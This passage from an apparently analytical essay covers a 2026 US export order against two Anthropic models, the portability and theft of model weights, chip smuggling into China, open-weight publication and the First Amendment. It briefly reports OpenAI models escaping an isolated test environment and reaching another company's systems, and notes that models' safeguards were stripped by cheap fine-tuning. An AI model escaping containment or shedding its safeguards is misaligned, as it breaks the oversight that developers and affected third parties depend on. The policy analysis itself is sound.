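Rozenshtein's argument about outputs is more promising for the government. The regulations control information needed to develop or use certain items, so a model's instructions for building a cyber weapon might be controlled technology. The user receives those instructions, so they have clearly been released. But this argument would justify controlling particular answers, whereas the order restricted two whole models. To justify restricting the models, the department would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the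 point in dispute. It would also have to say which controlled items the answers could help someone make. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any.

The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own staff, because some foreign employees worked directly with the weights, and giving them the file was probably a release. Rozenshtein notes that this part could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The second letter exempted them.

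### A worldwide order

The military-intelligence provision covers particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick's order restricted every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but finds no precedent for using that risk to justify such a broad restriction.

The department did not publicly explain why the order was so broad. It could have argued that a Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Canada, so a ban on users in Russia alone would not stop diversion. That is a reasonable argument for restrictions beyond Russia, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed a licence to serve a known and trusted customer, such as a British government agency.

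The emerging-technology provision, Section 4817, avoids this problem because it is not confined to certain countries or users, but its procedure creates a different one. Although the section mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control, it applies to technologies that several agencies have identified together, after public comment.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the restriction. In the letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817 before treating the models as emerging technology. They also asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do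 to get the restriction lifted.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but that BIS doesn't need their approval to require a company to apply for one.

This answer fits § 744.22(b), the military-intelligence provision, better than § 4817, the emerging-technology provision. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS act quickly and alone, but only against a risk tied to certain countries. Section 4817 has no country limit, but it calls for other agencies to take part. The department cited both, though probably neither supports an order that was worldwide as well as unreviewed.

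Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built Fable 5 into its products and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked a federal judge to set the order aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, which made the request largely moot.

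### Government by letter

While testifying, Kessler was also asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

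Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which models were likely to need a licence.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government advanced models up to 30 days before release. Another member of the committee, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that ignores the scheme therefore risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

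Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Kessler's account of an independent risk assessment counters this suspicion, but the government has not published the assessment.

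### What allies lost

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or any remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. One of them was the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and was evaluating the models when it lost access. The Next Web (2026) reported that the European Union raised the matter with the White House rather than Anthropic.

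Fable 5 had been public for three days and Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of partners, so few organisations can have come to depend on either. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) found that foreign reactions focused less on Fable 5 than on the precedent the restrictions set. A government that relies on an American model to defend its networks now has to plan for the possibility of losing it overnight. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

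The partial return of Mythos 5 favoured American institutions. Under the letter of 26 June, a British citizen working for a listed American company could use the model again, but the British government's testers could not. On 30 June, although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its foreign partners.

### How the order differed from the 2025 rule

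| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | Training with 10^26 operations or more | A letter naming two models |
| What it covered | Copies of the weights, but not queries | The models, including access over the internet |
| Whom it shut out | Mainly companies with headquarters outside 19 countries | Every foreign person, including Anthropic's own staff |
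| Notice | Four months between publication and the compliance date | None |
| Whether place mattered | Yes, for where a copy was stored | For where the user was, but not for where the weights were |

A developer could estimate in advance whether the 2025 rule would apply by counting operations. Nobody outside the government could have predicted the June order this way, because it set no threshold and the department gave no standard for choosing these two models.

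The order also restricted allies and employees more than the 2025 rule did. Under the 2025 rule, the bank in Paris could have kept a covered model in a secure building, and the software company in Bengaluru could have queried one. In June 2026, both needed a licence to keep or query the two named models. The 2025 rule also exempted an American developer's permanent staff, whatever their nationality. Under the June order, an Indian engineer in San Francisco could keep using Mythos 5 with a green card, because US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but not with a temporary work visa.

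The restrictions had little to do with the weights themselves. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that frontier models typically stay on servers in the United States while access to their abilities crosses the border. A Canadian user would have been a foreign person whether Anthropic's server was in Virginia or Dublin. An American on holiday in Paris is a harder case. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, but the letter also covers "any destination worldwide", so if access is an export, the American needed a licence too.

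Control over access is much easier to enforce than control of the file. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in an evening and restore it less than three weeks later. If the bank in Paris had held its own copy, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped the bank from using it. BIS would have had to order the bank itself to stop, and hope that the bank and the French government agreed.

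### Sorting users by nationality

The order required Anthropic to know its users' citizenship, which internet companies rarely check. A network address roughly shows where a person is connecting from, and a payment card usually shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. Many people also use the model through another company's product. Anthropic would have known that Legion was an American customer, but not necessarily that some of its developers were Canadian.

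The second letter made compliance much easier because it listed organisations and exempted their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list. This check works for a few large institutions with contracts and named contacts, but not for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for.

The evidence that users could not be sorted by citizenship comes mostly from Anthropic. Reddie notes that switching the models off for everyone may also have served a political purpose, since it showed every American user the disruption the order caused. Both explanations can be true. Anthropic faced criminal penalties from a Friday evening onwards, so it had good reason not to rely on guesses about citizenship.

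With several months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to check its users' nationality. Banks check identity documents for millions of customers, and a developer could ask for a passport before opening an account, though it would lose some users and have to hold a great deal of sensitive data. Eighteen days was too short to find out how serious those drawbacks would be or how well the checks would work. It is also unknown how many foreign users would have borrowed an American's account, because the American accounts did not work either.

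It is also unclear whether the order kept anything from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used other models in the meantime. But the order took effect quickly, mainly because one San Francisco company, Anthropic, ran both models and obeyed. BIS had this power over Anthropic regardless of the users' nationality, but would not have had it over a developer in Beijing.

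## How much more easily do weights move than the hardware that trained them?

In June 2026 Anthropic could not have switched off a copy of the weights that someone else already held, so how far the law can follow a model depends partly on how easily its weights can leave the developer's control. The obvious comparison is with the chips used to train models, which the United States has tried to keep out of China since October 2022.

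### Moving the file

The example model takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 2.24 × 10^13 bits. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, the transfer takes

2.24 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 2,240 seconds

or about 37 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes can buy, it takes a little over six hours. Kimi K3 as Moonshot published it, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 21 minutes or three and a half hours. Either version fits on one portable drive.

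The rate limit in BIS's 2025 storage conditions would have stretched the same transfer from 37 minutes to six months. But the limit works only on machines where the owner has installed it. Once a copy reaches a machine without one, copying it from there takes 37 minutes again.

Because copying leaves the original in place, a developer whose file someone has copied has lost nothing that it could notice by taking stock.

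### Moving the hardware

Nvidia builds its Blackwell Ultra chips into racks of 72, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,389 racks. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, a page by the vendor iFactory, puts each rack at 3,000 pounds. The racks would therefore weigh about 1,900 tonnes, or roughly 80 lorry loads.

A rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts in operation, according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, so the chips and their servers need 183 to 194 megawatts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks large data centres, estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. That would bring the whole site to 220 to 290 megawatts, between 2 and 3 per cent of New York City's peak demand.

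Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of an AI data centre at $29 billion per gigawatt of total power, so this one would cost between $6 billion and $8.5 billion. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reported from Epoch AI's data that gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. A site a quarter of that size could be quicker, especially in an existing building.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The Blackwell chips in these racks are more than twice as fast and might finish in under two weeks.

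A cluster of this size is no longer exceptional. Colossus 1 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in the world when it reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Its successor, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and, at the same speed per chip, could reach the threshold of the 2025 weight control in about two days.

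The chips are portable enough to move in 80 lorries, but a training cluster also needs a power supply, cooling and a building, which are hard to move. A smuggler who gets the chips across a border still needs a site that provides all three.

### What leaves a trace

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find computing power easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models. Others can detect large training runs by their electricity use, governments can deny people access to the chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. Very few factories make advanced chips. Each server also has a serial number, and each shipment produces invoices and customs forms.

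Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them through satellite images and building permits, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared one by its heat. But electricity use alone does not show whether a site is training a model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises a false alarm. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as electricity use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated.

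Ansari also considers chips that would count and report their own operations. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop these, and it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

A copied weights file comes with no manufacturer's label or customs form, and whoever holds it can change its name and date. A developer that obtains a suspect copy can still identify the model by comparing the weights with its own. It can also hide a watermark in each copy it gives out. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy of one of its models. The company could identify the source of the leak, but people were already sharing the file.

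Other files sometimes reveal more about the training hardware than the weights do. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) worked out from settings in Tencent's training code that the Chinese company had used modern Nvidia data centre chips. They could not identify the exact chip from the code, although Tencent had named it in the accompanying notes. They had the code only because Tencent had published it.

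### How many chips get through anyway?

Many chips have reached China despite serial numbers and customs forms. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in through 2025, about a third of all China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be enough for more than six clusters like the one above, although the chips are spread among many buyers.

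The institute estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one handles. Dealers there trade restricted chips fairly openly because Chinese law allows it. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

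The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption about what share of smuggling becomes known. It assumed about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Earlier estimates are compatible with its result. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), estimated around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. This agreement is only weak support because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

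The biggest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of those servers went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. One of the three, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large.

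Other cases follow a similar pattern:

- In December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips, in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A local company and its owner pleaded guilty.
- Police arrested the head of a Californian technology company over $300 million worth of servers that had allegedly gone through Malaysia and Singapore on false papers, according to Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.
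- In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports.

Penalties have not ended the trade. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over 12 months, more than half of it from one case about chip-making equipment. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) was still mapping active routes through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Some chips go first to lawful buyers in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies that bought chips and leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia.

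Still, stealing hardware leaves a gap in the inventory, which copying a file does not. After the servers in the Super Micro case had gone to China, the defendants allegedly replaced them with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and a security camera recorded them doing it. The suspicions about Megaspeed, the data centre company with an office in Singapore, also rest on a count. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. There may be an innocent explanation, but the difference gave people a reason to ask for one.

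A single leak of a model's weights gives away the whole model, whereas controls on chips can fail often and still keep most chips from a rival. Epoch AI's central estimate is that leaked chips account for about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### How well do developers guard the weights?

The standard reference on weight theft is a 2024 study by the research institute RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 kinds of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. RAND concluded that avoiding significant security gaps was "highly challenging". People in the field still use the five security levels it defined. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can resist criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 could withstand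 a state that had made it a top target.

Developers do not publish their level, so the available estimates are informed guesses. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts them broadly at level 3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight protection among the common elements of twelve developers' safety policies, but these commitments are little evidence of what developers do in practice.

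According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models in what it believed was an isolated environment when the models found a way out and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole any weights, but the incident suggests some caution about developers' confidence in their own security, since a leading developer had misjudged how well its machines were isolated.

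If level 3 is about right, intelligence services are the attackers most likely to succeed. They are also the attackers most likely to have a large data centre in which to use the stolen weights.

RAND concluded in a follow-up study that weights are easier to protect than the ideas behind a model's training, because those ideas are spread across many people and documents. A 2.8-terabyte file of weights sits on a limited number of machines, and its owner can monitor the connections that lead out of them. But a developer might never learn that someone had copied its weights, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that there have been none.

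### A stolen model still needs chips

Someone who copies a frontier model's weights onto a portable drive still needs hardware with a lot of fast memory to run the model, so the weights may not be beyond control.

AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. Each chip has 288 gibibytes of memory and held about 191 gibibytes of weights. All the weights must be loaded, even though each token uses only a few of them, because the next token may need different ones. The example file, which is 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, would not fit in the eight chips' combined memory of about 2.5 terabytes. It would need ten chips, which in practice means two servers with 16 chips in total.

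Sixteen chips cost about half a million dollars at $31,000 each, the approximate average implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. A criminal gang, a mid-sized company or almost any government could afford that. Chip controls would hardly prevent the purchase. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies only from the equivalent of 333 B200s, and even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips would have enough memory for several thousand copies.

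Serving many people at once takes many chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by replaying long recorded coding sessions, in which the model works through a task with tools, on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Total output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions, or roughly one per chip, because the server ran short of memory for their text.

To offer the stolen model to 100,000 people at once for long coding sessions, a company would need about 100,000 chips, as many as the training cluster. For ordinary chat, it would need around 11,000 H100s, based on the earlier estimate that 760 could serve about 7,000 people. Both figures are rough. The coding figure comes from tests made within days of the model's release, and better software and larger groups of linked chips should lower it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends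 groups of 64 or more.

Even the smaller service would be far above the threshold in the November rule. It would also have an electricity bill, suppliers and many customers who could reveal it, so a government that cannot find the file may still be able to find a business built on it. Few places could host the larger service. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

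This constraint is weakest against China. If the smuggled chips make up a third of its computing power, China has the equivalent of about two million H100s in total, more than enough to run either service. But a Chinese company could not use the chips running a stolen model to train or run its own models.

### A copy ages, but nobody can recall it

A stolen model also falls behind as newer models improve. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company's network as the best model of eighteen months before. Someone who had stolen the older model would by then have had a much weaker tool than the best public one.

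Tests of Kimi K3, which is free to download, give some idea of how much a thief would gain by stealing the weights of a more advanced closed model. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared it with the leading closed models, after switching off the closed models' safeguards. The most capable closed models gained full control of a program in about 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Yet on DeepSWE, a test of general programming, Moonshot AI reported 67.5 for Kimi K3 and 70.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A thief who stole closed weights would therefore have gained little over downloading Kimi K3 for ordinary programming, but much more for hacking.

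How much the risk from a stolen model falls as the model ages depends on the threat. A rival government that steals a model to have the best one loses that advantage when a better one appears. In cybersecurity, defenders with newer models can find and repair the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with an old copy, if they act. Instructions for making a nerve agent do not go out of date, so a model that could give them when it was stolen can still give them ten years later.

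Meanwhile, the copy becomes cheaper to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Much of that fall comes from smaller models that do the same work, which doesn't make a large stolen model cheaper to run. But Gomes also cites evidence that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the half-million-dollar pair of servers would cost about $170,000 after three years. People already run compressed versions of smaller models on home computers, where no cloud provider can see what they do.

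The people BIS worried about most may not need many chips. A group looking for weaknesses in a power company's software needs a handful of model sessions running day and night, which two servers can provide. The servers would draw about 30 kilowatts, far too little to show up on a satellite image or stand out in a city's electricity demand. The group could also remove the model's safeguards. Researchers Gomes cites did this to earlier models in minutes for less than a dollar.

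The developer cannot take the model back from such a group. Chips wear out, and police can seize them. Police can also seize a server that holds stolen weights, but neither they nor the developer can tell how many other copies exist.

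## What is left to control once weights are published or a model is imitated?

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of them on purpose, and BIS did not try to prevent this in 2025. An American developer with a covered model would have needed a licence to send the file to the software company in Bengaluru, but it could have posted the same file on a public website where that company and anyone else could download it.

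### Why publication takes a file outside the rules

The exclusion for published information in § 734.7 of the EAR is older than language models. Export controls keep an item from particular recipients, which is pointless once any of them can get it from a library or a website. The exclusion also keeps BIS from regulating scientific publishing, including some of the steps before publication. Researchers may send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to foreign co-authors or reviewers without a licence if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it.

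The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights in two places in the AI Diffusion Rule. It excluded them from ECCN 4E091, and it ended its conditions for validated end users with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication". BIS wrote that nothing in those conditions should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A data centre owner that was barred from keeping a covered model in an unaudited building in Nairobi could therefore still publish the model's weights.

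The word "intentional" would matter if a thief posted a closed model online. Section 734.7 does not explicitly require the owner's consent, so on a literal reading the posting would take the weights outside the EAR. Prosecutors could still charge the thief over anything sent abroad before the file became public. A model released under a licence that limits commercial use probably still counts as published if anyone may pass the file on, because the test is about dissemination.

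### Was the exclusion sensible?

The practical case for exempting published weights is that officials cannot enforce controls after release. Reddie's article in Tech Policy Press explains that open-weight models are treated this way because nobody can contain their distribution once they are released. But before publication, the developer may have the only copy, and a licence requirement would work at least as well as it does for a private sale, since publication is hard to hide.

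Open weights also have benefits that a private sale lacks. In an August industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that models people can inspect, modify and run on their own machines make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. This matters most where computing power is scarce. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with AI chips, according to a count cited by Gomes. An organisation elsewhere can still download a small model and run it on an ordinary server.

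Gomes also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised channels. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that their staff used banned chatbots. Neither shows what happens when a developer keeps its weights private.

One argument against excluding published weights from export controls is that BIS's reasons for controlling weights apply more strongly to a file anyone can have. A buyer in Bengaluru might remove a model's safeguards, but someone among millions of downloaders certainly will. The NTIA, also part of the Commerce Department, lists arguments for restriction in its review of open models, including that withholding models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop and that withholding the most advanced models might stop rival countries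 from building on them. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press adds that a company should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes its model, since publishing is a separate business decision.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. This shows that fine-tuning services carry a risk, but a provider can screen the examples, close the account and repair the weakness, which it cannot do once the weights are on someone else's computer.

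In early 2025 the exclusion probably did little harm, because few companies want to give away a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. A company that earns its money elsewhere has less reason to withhold its weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them.

The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models, collect evidence, and keep the option of restricting certain future classes of weights if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. That seems a better policy than a permanent exemption, but a restriction on publishing would have to survive a court challenge.

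### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. Two disputes over encryption in the 1990s tested whether export licensing was such a restraint.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, refused him permission to share the source code or the paper that described the program. Bernstein sued and won, according to an essay in Lawfare, a law and national security site. The district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

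By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. In 1999 two of the three judges agreed with Bernstein. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and that panel never ruled.

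Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. In 2000 another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges assessing a restriction should also consider that code makes machines do things. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The two cases are good authority that source code can be speech, but neither produced a binding appeal decision barring the government from requiring a licence to post it.

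### Are weights speech?

Weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle, because nobody can learn how a model works by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. They look more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats weights as functional, so that sharing them is conduct rather than speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a limit on sending weights targets what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

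Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a restriction no broader than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, reaches a related conclusion about what models write, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails.

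The functional view seems stronger for the file itself, since most people who download weights want to run them. But published weights also convey information to researchers, who study them to learn how a model represents facts or what makes it refuse a request. Some developers publish weights for that purpose. A court could protect the publication of weights without accepting that every transfer of a model is speech.

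Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to justify a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. The court must also rule promptly.

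Current export law has few procedural safeguards. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was not based on any published standard. If Congress required a licence for publication but kept these procedures, a developer could raise most of the objections that the Ninth Circuit judges made in 1999.

Neither side has to accept Vagle's compromise. If sending weights is only conduct, the government need not provide the safeguards. If weights are pure speech, a fair procedure is not enough, because the restriction must also pass strict scrutiny. A short deadline is also a problem, since testers may need weeks to find a dangerous ability and nobody can reverse a mistaken approval. Still, the safeguards are a small burden and make a court less likely to strike down the whole scheme.

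Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. One recent case does help the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. But Congress had passed the law specifically for that purpose, and the court stressed the app's collection of Americans' data.

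All of this concerns American publishers. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, has no First Amendment right to publish there, although Americans may have a right to receive what it publishes. A US licence requirement would therefore bind the companies with the strongest constitutional protection. But Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Chinese companies now lead in releasing open models.

### What the moving floor would have left under control

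BIS designed the moving floor, F, to remove closed models from ECCN 4E091 as open ones overtook them. If the rule had stayed in force, Kimi K3 would have been its first serious test. Sharma reports that, by independent measures, the model was within one generation of the American frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, suggested that the gap might be quarters rather than years.

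Yet Kimi K3 would probably not have moved the floor at all, because F counts operations. Moonshot trained the model's predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used as many as 50 trillion for Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, the main training run took

6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

or less than a third of 10^26. Later rounds of training would add to this, but they would have to take more than twice as many operations as the main run to reach the threshold. F could still be higher than Kimi K3's own total if Moonshot kept its best methods secret, since BIS defined F by the most efficient published methods. A newer open model could also have raised F.

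On this estimate, the working threshold would still have been 10^26 operations in late 2026. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would have needed a licence even if Kimi K3 outperformed it on every task. BIS seems to have assumed that better open models would take more and more computation, but Chinese developers were short of chips and so had strong reason to improve their models without using more computation.

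Continued control would still have had some point, because the gap was much wider in some fields than in others. The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 show this for hacking. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for the previous best open model |
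| Full code execution, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 for the most capable closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |

Kimi K3 could evidently get partway to full code execution, the last and most severe stage of an exploit, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting this or the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

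The closed models ran without their safeguards, so the gap is larger than an ordinary customer would have seen. This is the right comparison for an export control because a thief with the weights would have seen the full gap. The 32 per cent figure is less certain because it comes from a single benchmark with few tasks.

BIS planned to choose the best published model by an aggregate of benchmarks, which would have hidden differences between fields. On general programming, Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5. Suppose the next open model is just as good on average but still weak at writing exploits, and matching it takes 5 × 10^26 operations. The floor would then free closed models trained with 4 × 10^26 operations from control, including any that could take over a web browser.

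### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights they publish, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". For an open model, the obvious places to look for chokepoints are before publication and among the goods and services its developer needs.

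The November 2026 rule on data centres applies at one of them, since it makes no exception for customers that plan to publish their models. An August 2026 article in Just Security identifies another, chip-making equipment, where controls still impose real costs and delays. The article also concludes that the controls can no longer determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread the work around the world. Moonshot's success is consistent with both claims, because the controls may well have slowed the company without stopping it.

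A second possibility is to act against the developer. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. A listing only restricts what others may send to a company, so an American could still download a listed developer's model. The developer could also still download anything that Americans publish. The listing would hurt the developer mainly by cutting off chips, software and cloud services for its next model.

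China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese release because, before Moonshot uploads the file, Beijing has authority over the company that Washington lacks. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

Once weights are published, even the rules on controlled information are hard to apply. Another Just Security article points out that controlled information in a model's answers remains a problem whatever governments do about weights. A provider in Texas might count as exporting such an answer, but when an engineer in Bengaluru runs Kimi K3 on a local machine and asks it about turbine blades, the answer crosses no border.

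### Copying what a model can do

Through distillation, a rival can acquire some of a closed model's ability without ever touching its weights. It trains its own "student" model to reproduce the answers of the existing model, the "teacher". For each token t in the teacher's answer, the training program reduces the loss

L = −log q(t)

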